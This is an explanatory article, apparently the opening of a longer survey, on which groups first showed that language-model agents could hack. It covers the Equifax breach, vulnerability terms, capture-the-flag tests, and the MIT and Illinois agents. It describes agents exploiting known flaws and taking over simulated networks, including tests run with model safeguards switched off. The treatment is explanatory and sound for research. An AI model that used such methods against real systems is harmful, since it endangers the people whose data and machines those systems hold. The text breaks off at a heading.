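# First demonstrations of AI hacking: who reached each milestone, and when

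## What hacking involves and what AI systems were asked to do

Hacking means getting a computer system to do something its owner did not intend, such as releasing files or running a stranger's commands. Criminals and spies do it, and so do professional testers, whom owners pay to find weak points before attackers do. Between 2023 and 2026, security firms, universities, AI developers and government institutes tested how much of this work AI systems could do, and several announced that a system had done some part of it for the first time. These systems run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

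Such announcements are easy to misread because "exploited a vulnerability" can mean either that the AI used a flaw described on a public website or that it found an unreported one and worked out how to use it. The second takes far more work, and the difference is easiest to see in a real attack.

### One attack from start to finish

A typical attack on a company has five stages: finding a flaw in a piece of software, writing code that takes advantage of it, using the code to enter one machine, moving from there to others, and taking data. Different people can do different stages. In the 2017 theft of data from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, the attackers seem to have done only the last three. The best short account is *Data Protection* (2018), which the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, based largely on documents from Equifax and its security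 consultant.

In early March 2017, a US government team publicized a flaw in Apache Struts, a free and widely used set of components for building web applications. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a server. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the server behind the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They got in with ready-made software from an unknown source, confirmed that they could run commands, and took nothing.

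Equifax had also received the warning and circulated it among its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the portal never saw it. The company's own scan, a week after the announcement, missed the flaw. The portal was still vulnerable on May 13, when attackers came in again. (GAO treats this as a separate incident and does not establish whether they were the same people.) From the portal, the attackers queried other systems and found a data store containing unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these to get into 48 databases unrelated to the portal, in addition to the three connected to it.

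They ran about 9,000 queries and carried the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections, which looked like ordinary traffic. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but it wasn't working properly because a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. On July 29, about 76 days into the breach, an administrator replaced the certificate, inspection resumed, and signs of the intrusion immediately appeared. By then the attackers had reached personal information on at least 145.5 million people.

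The attackers used the software flaw only to get in. The rest of the attack depended on looking around, recognizing a password file, and avoiding detection.

### Flaws, and the code that uses them

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend, such as the flaw in Apache Struts. Most of the definitions in the glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also cover weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, which would include Equifax's unencrypted passwords. The AI demonstrations that involve finding or using a vulnerability nearly always concern software flaws.

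An **exploit** is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as data or control. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) gives the example of a vulnerability in iwconfig, a small utility program. The exploit is a particular input that uses this bug to give the user a command prompt with full control of the machine.

Once somebody discloses a vulnerability, it usually gets an entry in a public catalogue, the **CVE** list. The catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, and each record has a number, a brief description and references to reports and advisories. CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A CVE number is good evidence that a flaw was reported and catalogued, but weaker evidence of who or what found it, because the finder's identity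 is not part of a record's basic contents.

A **one-day** is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. It can remain a one-day for much longer than a day, as the Struts flaw did at Equifax, where it was still unpatched more than two months after the announcement. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds or uses it. Brumley describes a contestant called Loki who used three zero-days at the 2016 hacking competition Pwn2Own, breaking into a fully updated laptop through Google's Chrome browser within two minutes and then doing the same to Microsoft Edge and Apple Safari over two days. After Loki reported the vulnerabilities and the companies issued updates, they became one-days for everyone who had not installed the updates.

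Many of the flaws in later sections are **memory-safety bugs**, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Heartbleed, for example, let an attacker retrieve the private memory of a program that used OpenSSL, 64 kilobytes at a time and as often as they liked, according to *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. That memory could include passwords and secret keys. Heartbleed only allowed reading, but a bug that allows writing can be worse, because an attacker may be able to take control of the program by overwriting the data that determines what it does next.

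The standard automatic way to look for such bugs is **fuzzing**, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer aimed at an image viewer, for example, would open millions of slightly damaged picture files and keep the ones that crashed it. A crash is a good sign of a bug, but turning that bug into an exploit takes much more work. Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University ran Mayhem, its automatic bug-finding system, on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. The run produced 2.6 million crashes, which were traced to 13,875 new bugs. Mayhem produced an exploit that opened a command prompt for 250 of those bugs, fewer than two in a hundred. A skilled person could probably have exploited more of them, so the ratio describes only one tool, but it shows why finding a zero-day and building a working exploit for it count as two achievements.

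### The tasks, from practice targets to real networks

A language model on its own only produces text. To hack anything, it has to work as an **agent**, using tools in a loop and choosing each action based on the results of the last. An agent might scan a network, find that one server runs an old version of a program, and try that server first. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such agents, divides them into a core model and surrounding modules for perception, memory, planning and action. The surrounding software matters for the record of firsts because the same model can succeed with one set of tools and fail with another.

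Researchers mostly began with **capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs)**, in which the solver exploits a weakness deliberately placed in a practice target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The flag might be in a file that only the administrator of a mock website can open, so retrieving it proves the break-in. CTFs are cheap to run and easy to score, and they show progress clearly. Before April 2025, no model had completed the expert-level exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A year later, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a model from the AI company Anthropic had a 73% success rate on them. But CTF solvers know that a solution exists, which nobody examining real software can count on. AISI points out that even the expert-level exercises test single skills, while a real attack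 involves dozens of linked steps across many machines.

A **cyber range**, a simulated network of several machines on which a whole attack can be rehearsed, is meant to fill that gap. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, from first scouting to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The range had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The Equifax attackers, by contrast, stayed inside for two and a half months partly because they blended in with normal traffic.

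The milestones that groups have claimed can all be set against the Equifax attack:

| Milestone | What the system has to do | Where it falls in the Equifax attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice exercise | Retrieve the flag from a practice target | Nowhere; it drills one skill, such as running commands on a server |
| One-day exploitation | Use a disclosed vulnerability on software that still contains it | Entry through the dispute portal |
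| Zero-day discovery | Find a vulnerability the maintainers do not know about | Before the attack; the Struts flaw was already public |
| Working zero-day exploit | Gain data or control through such a vulnerability | Not needed |
| Takeover of a simulated network | Go from a first foothold to control of a cyber range | Entry and movement between machines, in rehearsal |
| Intrusion into a live network | Get into machines that a real organization depends on | Entry, for real; then possibly movement and theft |

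The table runs roughly from practice exercises to attacks with real consequences, but later milestones aren't necessarily harder. Equifax's attackers did enormous damage without using a zero-day. Likewise, an AI system could be able to break into a poorly maintained live network with a leaked password but unable to find a new bug in well-tested software, or the reverse. Reaching one milestone first is therefore little evidence that a system could reach the others.

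### From 2016 to late 2026

Programs could find and exploit flaws by themselves well before language models could. On August 4, 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven automatic systems played capture the flag against one another for more than eight hours, on custom software that nobody had analyzed (DARPA, 2016). An air gap prevented humans from helping them. Each system had to find vulnerabilities, write exploits that worked against its rivals' copies of the programs, and patch its own copies without breaking them or slowing them much. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize for ForAllSecure, the company that Brumley co-founded and runs.

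Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. According to Brumley, it had been ahead of some teams for two of the three days. In the Grand Challenge, it had found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and the rest by symbolic execution, a method of working out mathematically which inputs make a program follow a given path. Often symbolic execution reached a promising stretch of code and the fuzzer then found the bug there.

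Brumley, who had reason to praise the system, acknowledged its main limit, which was that it looked only for the kinds of vulnerability people had programmed it to find. Language models have general knowledge of code and take instructions in plain language, so it is reasonable to record their firsts separately. The firsts from 2023 to 2026 are firsts for systems built on language models. A claim that no "AI" had found or exploited an unknown flaw without human help before then is wrong by at least seven years.

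By late 2026, AI hacking had moved beyond the early demonstrations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that the company's model Astra had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits from them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that the models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network with their safeguards switched off. Attackers also use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them through already known weaknesses.

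## What counts as being first, and for which group

Most arguments about who reached a milestone first are about definitions rather than dates. In *The Neverending Quest for “Firsts”*, written for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2016) explains that the first computer could be the Harvard Mark I, the British Colossus, Konrad Zuse's Z3 or ENIAC, depending on whether a "computer" has to be electronic, programmable, general-purpose or some mixture of these. In AI hacking, rival announcements sometimes come only weeks or months apart, so a small change in the definition can change which one counts as first.

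### The parts of a claim

A reader checking a claim to be first needs to know which date it uses, how much the AI did without help, how realistic the target was, who verified the result, and how many qualifiers the claim depends on.

A previously unknown vulnerability has at least four dates: when the system found it, when someone told the maintainers, when the maintainers released a fix, and when the group published. These can be months apart because researchers usually wait to publish until users have had a chance to update. The discovery date is closest to what people mean by "first", but often the only evidence for it is the group's own logs. The date of the report to the maintainers is better supported because someone outside the group received the report, though the publication date is the only one anyone can check.

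A **priority date** is the date from which a group gets credit for a milestone under a stated rule. For AI hacking, the best rule is probably to use the date of first publication and note any earlier date that an outsider can vouch for. Scientists mostly follow the same rule, but Newton's supporters still accused Leibniz of plagiarism even though he had published on calculus first.

Systems described as "autonomous" get varying amounts of human help. People may choose the program to examine, point the system at a suspicious part of the code, throw out its false alarms, or turn the crash it found into an exploit. If a model writes fifty bug reports and a researcher picks out the one that is real, the researcher has helped find the bug. In DARPA's 2016 contest, an air gap kept people from helping the systems. A group testing a language model doesn't need an air gap, but it should list what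 people did.

Targets range from practice exercises to systems that people depend on, and those in between are hard to classify. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, described their targets as "real-world systems". The software was real, but the researchers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to avoid harming users. This meant that they had set up each target themselves and knew the flaw was there.

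Verifying a claim means checking both that the attack worked and that the AI did it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, capturing the flag proves that the attack worked. For a new bug, a fix from the maintainers is strong evidence that the bug existed, but the maintainers usually can't tell how much of the work the AI did. To check that, outsiders need the logs or a chance to rerun the system. Fang and colleagues judged by hand whether each attack had succeeded. At OpenAI's request, they kept their prompts out of the public paper but offered them to people who asked. There are good safety reasons to withhold prompts, but doing so makes a result harder to confirm.

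Mike Williams, a former curator at the Computer History Museum, used to say that anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun. Some qualifiers have a legitimate purpose. Google limited its 2024 claim about a bug in the database program SQLite to public examples, memory-safety bugs and widely used software, which made the claim easier to check. One way to test a claim is to remove its qualifiers one at a time and see which earlier result would then count as first. For example, if a claim about finding unknown bugs drops the qualifier "built on a language model", Mayhem's 2016 result came earlier.

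The historian Thomas Haigh uses another test, which Hsu quotes: "Would I care about this even if it were second?" Haigh would care about ENIAC's 1948 simulations of nuclear fission because they gave scientists at Los Alamos new results, but a trial program that prints a table of squares fails the test. By the same standard, a new flaw in software that millions of people use matters regardless of who found it, because someone has to fix it. A flag captured in a practice exercise is mostly interesting as a sign of progress.

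A claim to be first can also go beyond the evidence. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues wrote that they believed their results were the first examples of concrete harm from the most advanced models, but they also reported that the one flaw their agent found on a live website had led to no concrete harm.

### Establishing, confirming, extending, publicizing

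A group establishes a milestone by publishing the first demonstration that fits the definition, with enough evidence for outsiders to judge it. Suppose a university's agent takes over a simulated network of ten machines. If a company then does the same on a network of its own, that is a **confirmation**, a later demonstration that adds evidence for a milestone already shown. Taking over fifty machines against active defenders would extend the result. A newspaper story or a minister's speech would publicize the result without adding evidence, though the speech might influence policy more than the experiments do.

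Rerunning the original code to confirm a result helps rule out luck and mistakes, but a success by different people with a different model and different tools is much better evidence that the ability is general.

The **lead time** is the interval between the first demonstration of a milestone and the next independent demonstration by a different group. Independence is often a matter of degree. For example, a US court threw out the ENIAC patent in 1973 partly because one of the machine's inventors had seen an earlier computer demonstrated. The usual complication in AI hacking is that several groups use the same commercial model. When a better model goes on sale, all of them may succeed in the same month, and the short lead time then reflects the model's release more than anything the groups did.

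Reaching a milestone once is also different from reaching it reliably. Marc Weber, another curator at the museum, divides invention into an idea, a rudimentary working prototype, and a mature technology that people use for real work. ENIAC first ran in December 1945, but even after it came into regular use, The New York Times reported that only 5% of its 40-hour week went to production work. An agent that breaks into a server once in twenty attempts has reached the one-day milestone, but later getting it to work nearly every time is a separate achievement, and perhaps one more useful to an attacker.

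### Three invented cases

The first group to find a bug may not be the first to publish. For example, a university lab's agent finds an unknown bug in an image viewer on March 3. The lab tells the maintainers on March 5, they release a fix on April 20, and the lab publishes on June 1. A security company's system finds an unknown bug in a different program on April 2. The maintainers fix it within days, and the company publishes on April 10, announcing it as the first zero-day discovered by AI.

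The company published first, by 52 days, but the maintainers of the image viewer have an email showing that the lab had found its bug four weeks before the company found anything. The record should therefore include both the discovery and publication dates. The case also shows the main drawback of going by publication, which is that a group can lose credit because the maintainers it dealt with were slow.

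A claim to be first can be true only because it is narrowly worded. Suppose a company announces the first AI agent to exploit, without human help, a one-day vulnerability in hospital scheduling software. The claim is true because nobody had tried an agent on hospital scheduling software before. But a university paper had already shown an agent exploiting a one-day vulnerability without human help the previous year. The paper therefore gets credit for the one-day milestone, and the company's result confirms it.

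The other qualifiers have to stay because "without human help" and "one-day" describe what the system had to do. The kind of business that uses the software usually makes little difference to the task. The result might still pass Haigh's test, because a hospital would want to know about a working attack on its software even if it were the hundredth of its kind.

In February, a team in Lisbon posts a preprint reporting that its agent took over two of ten simulated networks with hints from a person. In August, a team in Seoul reports a takeover without hints. In November, the Lisbon team posts a new version of its preprint, in which a newer model takes over nine of the ten networks without hints.

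Seoul was first to achieve the takeover without hints, by three months, and Lisbon was first only for the takeover with hints. But arXiv, the site where many such papers first appear, would keep the Lisbon paper's February number and show its November text by default. A reader who combined the two would wrongly conclude that Lisbon had achieved the takeover without hints six months before Seoul.

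An arXiv paper's number shows when its first version was submitted, so a result added in a later version can be dated too early. Readers can check this because, according to *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv's guide to versions, every version has its own date stamp and the old ones stay public, partly so that people can verify who was first. arXiv doesn't let authors revise a paper without creating a new version, because that would in effect backdate the changes, which *To replace an article* describes as "open to abuse". *Incalmo* (2025) needs this check because its number dates from January 2025, but its current text reports results with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May of that year.

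### Results that nobody published

None of these rules helps with a result that stays secret. The clearest example comes from a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted on December 5, 2026. Each company had been testing unreleased models and had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in any particular program, so they aren't software vulnerabilities like those in the milestones, but secrecy creates the same problem for the record. The companies reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and said that they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

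Outsiders therefore can't tell which company was first. The US government referred to the discoveries on December 2, so they had been made by then, and the only other clue to their timing is the phrase "in recent months". The order of the names doesn't help, because Anthropic and OpenAI each put their own name first in their copies of the statement.

Anthropic published some less dangerous findings in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. If companies publish harmless findings and withhold serious ones, the public record will be least complete for the most important results.

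Groups other than companies also leave gaps in the public record. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for several sets of test tasks for AI agents. Its *Capability evaluations are not on track* notes that the British and American government institutes used one of them, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises called Cybench, to test models before release, and that testers have used other tasks privately. Intelligence agencies and criminals have even stronger reasons to keep quiet. "First" in this field can therefore only mean "first in public", and a long lead time may just mean that the next group to succeed didn't announce it.

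A group that needs secrecy can still protect its claim by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential document, a short code that would be different if anyone changed a word. Releasing the document later proves that it existed when the fingerprint was published. The joint statement doesn't include a fingerprint. If a company announces in 2027 that it did something in 2024, but has no fingerprint or dated message to an outsider, its priority date should be 2027.

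### Four kinds of group

Four kinds of group have an interest in these firsts:

- **Commercial groups** sell security products or services, and a first is good advertising.
- **Academic groups** work at universities, where being first brings publications, grants and jobs.
- **AI developers** train the models. They want to show what their models can do, and also to find out before customers or criminals do.
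- **Safety-motivated groups** test AI hacking, or fund tests of it, mainly to learn about risks from AI. AISI is one.

The groups that report these firsts all have a stake in them, because an impressive result helps a company sell its product and an alarming one helps a safety organization make its case.

The four groups overlap. AI developers are businesses too, and they employ people whose job is safety. ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, grew out of university research and won its prize money in a military-funded competition. DARPA doesn't fit any of the four. It paid for that competition and later for the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams used language models to find and fix bugs, but its purpose was to improve software defense, and risks from AI were not the main concern.

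Grants further blur the boundaries between the groups. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks, to measure how well AI agents could do consequential real-world work. It was willing to fund projects inside for-profit companies. It wanted advance notice if agents were about to outperform people broadly or become capable of causing catastrophes. Its staff decided that these benefits outweighed the risk that such benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI. The call closed in July 2024, after $25 million in grants.

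Five of these grants, totaling about $7.9 million, concerned hacking. The University of Illinois received $800,000 in January 2024 for benchmarks led by the computer scientist Daniel Kang, according to *University of Illinois Foundation*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. In July, Good Ventures gave Stanford $2,937,000 for a project led by Percy Liang and New York University $2,077,350 for work in partnership with an organization called New Foundry. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,721,079 for the University of Maryland and $400,000 for a project at Straumli, which is not a university.

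After the call closed, Kang received another $265,000 from Good Ventures in April 2025. Two months later, Good Ventures gave $3,390,000 for a benchmark at the University of California, Berkeley, meant to cover a cyberattack from start to finish. By then Kang also had support from Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by the former head of Google. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports that this support included computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. A single professor's project therefore involved a university, two safety-motivated organizations and an AI developer.

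### Which group gets the credit

There are four obvious ways to assign a result to a group, and they often disagree:

| Result | By employer | By funder | By stated purpose | By model supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-day exploits by Fang and colleagues, 2024 | Academic | Safety-motivated, in part | Find out whether AI agents can hack real software | AI developer (OpenAI) |
| Mayhem's win, 2016 | Commercial | Government (DARPA) | Win a contest in automatic attack and defense | None |
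| AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Safety-motivated | Government (UK) | Assess what advanced models can do | AI developer (Anthropic) |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | AI developer | The companies themselves | Learn what models can do before release; give defenders time | The same companies |

Going by employer is the easiest method to check, because affiliations are usually on the first page of a paper. It credits the people who did the work, but leaves out whoever wanted it done and paid for it.

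Going by funder fixes that, but it can give the funder too much credit. The Illinois paper on hacking websites came out in February 2024, a month after the Open Philanthropy grant. The authors thank Open Philanthropy for part of their funding, but much of the work may already have been under way when the grant was made. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals also ruled out projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. It was paying people to measure hacking ability, and any firsts were a by-product.

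Stated purpose is the hardest to use, since nearly everyone who publishes an attack says it will help defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI said so about their cryptographic findings, and a company selling a bug-finding product would say the same. What a group wrote before it had results is better evidence. Open Philanthropy's call, for example, set out the concern about catastrophic risk months before most of the grants.

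Credit for a first should go to the researchers who carried out the demonstration, not to the company that supplied the model. Most demonstrations since 2023 have run on commercial models, so crediting suppliers would assign almost every first to a few AI developers. The model can be the most important component. Of the ten that Fang and colleagues tried on one-day vulnerabilities, only OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded at all. But OpenAI didn't design the experiment or choose the targets.

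The most sensible approach is to credit each result to the researchers' employer and note the funder and model supplier separately. An organization's stated purpose then matters only for deciding whether it is safety-motivated. The Illinois results count as academic work with safety-motivated funding and an OpenAI model. Crediting them to the AI safety movement would require counting funders, which would also mean crediting DARPA with Mayhem.

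## Exploiting known vulnerabilities

In April 2024, University of Illinois researchers made the largest early claim to the one-day milestone, reporting that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 13 of 15 publicly disclosed flaws. By then, university researchers had been testing language models on practice machines for most of a year, and an MIT group had already published an agent that broke into a machine through a known flaw. Which group was first depends on how much of the exploit the AI has to produce itself.

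### Practice targets in 2023 and early 2024

*Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023), one of two early tests that appeared in August 2023, connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and told it to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control. A script ran each command the model suggested, showed it the output and asked for the next one, with no person in between. Over tens of runs, the model routinely reached root. But it was given the ordinary account, so it never had to break in from outside, and it usually succeeded by finding careless settings rather than a flaw in a program.

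Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, tested language models on 13 practice machines by having an expert tester carry out each of the model's instructions and report the result. The testers were told not to correct even obvious mistakes, but they did fix commands meant for a different version of a tool and used their own knowledge to operate programs with graphical interfaces. GPT-4 finished five machines, none rated hard. Google's Bard finished two and GPT-3.5 one. The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already learned, so the group built PentestGPT, a system that keeps a running outline of the attack. It completed 58.6% more of the individual steps than GPT-4 did on its own. The paper's current text mentions nine months of public use, so some of these figures may date from after August 2023.

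*Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 without a human go-between. The test set, InterCode-CTF, consisted of 100 capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. GPT-4 had ten turns at a command line for each exercise and solved 40, nearly always within three or four turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes.

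Google DeepMind used the same exercises in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues, March 2024). Its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) similarly says that in the company's own tests, the models solved entry-level exercises but struggled when they had to explore and plan further ahead.

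Low scores like these partly reflected the setup. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF exercises with newer OpenAI models, extra tools and up to five attempts at each. Even the June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 40 solved to 53 when they gave it ten attempts instead of one. They also suspected that some of the answers were in the models' training data. An agent told to submit flags without doing the exercises got nine right, although seven of those may just have been easy. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises the general problem that checking only the flag doesn't show how the agent got it. The same problem affects tests on known vulnerabilities, because an agent may be able to find a working exploit by searching the web.

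### MIT's agent, October 2023

*LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT agent that used GPT-3.5 to attack a single sandboxed machine from the outside. The attack had three stages: reconnaissance (finding out what the machine was running), exploitation, and exfiltration (taking data out). At each step the model picked a stage, wrote commands for it, summarized the output and judged whether the commands had worked. Ordinary software ran the commands and carried the results forward, because the model kept no memory between requests.

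The target was Metasploitable 2, a practice machine full of known flaws. The agent had the machine's address and a standard set of attack tools, including Metasploit, which comes with ready-made exploits. It scanned the machine, identified an old version of a file-transfer program with a well-known backdoor, and used the Metasploit exploit for that backdoor to gain full control. It then gathered system files into an archive but failed to send the archive out, and stopped as if it had finished. The first two stages therefore worked, but the third didn't. The researchers had already made the third stage easier by limiting it to files that exist on every Linux machine, because the model had kept getting lost among the folders.

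To test how reliable the exploitation stage was, the group exposed ten services one at a time and ran the agent against each ten times. By the group's count, the agent got in on 51 of the 100 tries. It succeeded every time on the file-transfer program and the PostgreSQL database, and never on four other services. One of those four was not vulnerable, and the other three mostly required something other than a ready exploit, such as guessing a weak password.

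Moskal and colleagues called the demonstration primitive and said a novice could have found similar commands with a web search. The agent did the novice's work of finding the commands, adjusting them and interpreting the results. The paper's title refers to such novices as "script kiddies", hackers who use other people's tools with little understanding. The target was a single machine, so the agent never had to move between machines, as later agents did on simulated networks.

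An appendix to the paper reproduces a scan dated March 6, 2023, so the experiments were under way about seven months before publication. The priority date is still October 2023 under the publication rule, because the only evidence for the March date is the group's own output. A US government contract funded this academic work.

### Illinois, February 2024: websites

In the first Illinois paper, which Open Philanthropy partly funded, Fang and colleagues built sandboxed websites with 15 flaws and told an agent to hack them without saying what the flaws were. The agent had a browser, a terminal and six public documents about web hacking, and it got five tries of up to ten minutes at each flaw. GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15 and GPT-3.5 on one. Eight open models, which anyone can download, succeeded on none. When the researchers took away the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4 did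 about as badly as GPT-3.5.

The websites ran real databases and server software, but the researchers had set up the flaws themselves, so these were practice targets rather than one-days. For a more realistic test, they pointed the agent at about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, of a kind that lets an attacker insert a script into a page that other people view. The researchers couldn't find contact details for the site's creator and withheld the site's name, so no maintainer has confirmed the flaw and outsiders can't check it.

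On February 19, 2024, security researcher Chris Rohlf argued in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp had long found and exploited the same kinds of flaw by trial and error. Without a comparison to those tools, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker any advantage. The authors had also said almost nothing about how they built their test websites and had kept their prompts private. Rohlf thought that finding one flaw in 50 sites was a poor result, especially as the authors had picked sites likely to be vulnerable.

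Rohlf was right that the comparison was missing, and its absence weakens any conclusion about danger. It doesn't affect the record of firsts, which covers only systems built on language models. He overstated one point when he described the flaw on the live site as not exploitable. The authors had reported only that they found no concrete harm, because the site held no personal information. He also had a view to defend, since he objected to what he called the "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for security and must be controlled.

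### Illinois, April 2024: fifteen one-days

The second Illinois paper, dated April 11, tested flaws in real-world software. Fang and colleagues took 14 vulnerabilities from the CVE list and one, a database attack called ACIDRain, from an academic paper. Thieves had used a form of ACIDRain to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. All 15 vulnerabilities were in open-source software that the researchers could install in a sandbox, including website plugins, Python packages and a program for running containers, which are isolated compartments for software. More than half were rated high or critical in severity.

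The agent was only 91 lines of code and gave the model a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a way to edit files, and web search. Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five tries. The other nine models exploited none. GPT-4's two failures were on Iris, a web application whose menus it couldn't operate, and Hertzbeat, whose detailed description was in Chinese while the prompt was in English.

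The researchers also tried two standard security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, and neither found any of the flaws. Rohlf had asked for this kind of comparison in February, but this one was not very informative. They acknowledged that the tools could not scan for several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages.

The paper gives two success rates for GPT-4, which had five tries at each of 15 flaws. It exploited 13 of the flaws at least once, a rate of 86.7%. Across all 75 tries its success rate was 40%, which means 30 tries worked.

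If the agent had had the same 40% chance of exploiting every flaw on each try, it would have exploited about 92% of them within five tries, since the chance of failing five times in a row would be 0.6⁵, or 8%. The true figure was a little lower because the agent failed every time on two flaws. The February paper lists results for each flaw, which show that the chances can be uneven. Its agent exploited two of the easy flaws on all five tries, but succeeded only once on three of the 11 flaws that counted as successes.

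The five-try rate matters more to an attacker who can easily try again. Rohlf himself noted in February that websites on the public internet can receive tens of thousands of automated requests within minutes, so a few failures would hardly stand out. The 40% rate is a better guide to how reliable the agent was and what an exploit cost. A run cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit. The paper gives a rough estimate of half an hour and $25 for a human expert.

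When Fang and colleagues withheld the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Without the description, the agent still identified the correct flaw in five cases, yet it exploited only one. At its usual success rate, it would have exploited about four of the five if finding the flaw had been the only obstacle. The numbers are small, but the descriptions seem to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. They may have explained how the flaw worked or given the agent something to search for online.

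In early April 2024, *end to end hacking with language models* concluded that GPT-4 couldn't support competent hacking agents, except perhaps with a lot of additional engineering. This doesn't contradict the Illinois result, because the Illinois agent started with a description of the flaw and so could skip much of the work of a complete attack.

### Could the agent have looked up the answers?

Rohlf answered the second paper too, in an article called *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. The article was out by April 22, when Koshy (2024) recommended it to the Dailydave security mailing list in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*. Rohlf pointed out that exploits for 11 of the flaws were already public, that the agent could search the web, and that the authors had released no code. The agent might therefore have found and used an existing exploit, which would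 be a much smaller achievement than devising its own.

The paper contains a partial answer to Rohlf's objection. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those. (These 11 needn't be the same 11 flaws mentioned earlier.) GPT-4 can't have memorized exploits for flaws that nobody had disclosed when it was trained, but web search would have given it access to anything published since.

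Another run with web search turned off would settle the question, as would the agent's logs, which would show what it looked up. The paper includes neither, and none of its authors posted in the Dailydave thread. Shanchieh Yang, who directs research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, told Gregory (2024) that September that he thought the 87% figure might be an overstatement.

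Still, the agent exploited 13 flaws, and Rohlf found public exploits for at most 11 of them, which leaves at least two for which he found none. Nobody can say how much help the agent had with those. Fang and colleagues wrote that many disclosures don't give step-by-step instructions, which implies that some do.

The objection applies differently to the MIT agent, which certainly used a public exploit because the researchers had given it a toolkit that included one. The flaw was also old enough that GPT-3.5's training data could have covered it. But Moskal and colleagues disclosed this and claimed nothing more, so the objection doesn't undermine their result. They claimed less than the Illinois group did, and their work is easier to check because they published more of it, including most of their prompts and the logic of the program that ran the agent. Anyone can also download the target.

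Fang and colleagues didn't cite the MIT paper. They wrote that, as far as they knew, all earlier work had dealt with toy problems or capture-the-flag exercises, and they described Happe and Cito's study as one in which a model assists a human. That was true of the part in which models drew up attack plans for testers, but the loop that gained root access ran without a person.

The MIT target was a practice machine, so it would probably have counted as a toy problem. But the backdoored file-transfer program was real software, and the Illinois targets were also in a sandbox. The Illinois test was better in other respects, because it covered more flaws, most of them only weeks or months old, and the researchers didn't supply a collection of exploits.

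### Who was first

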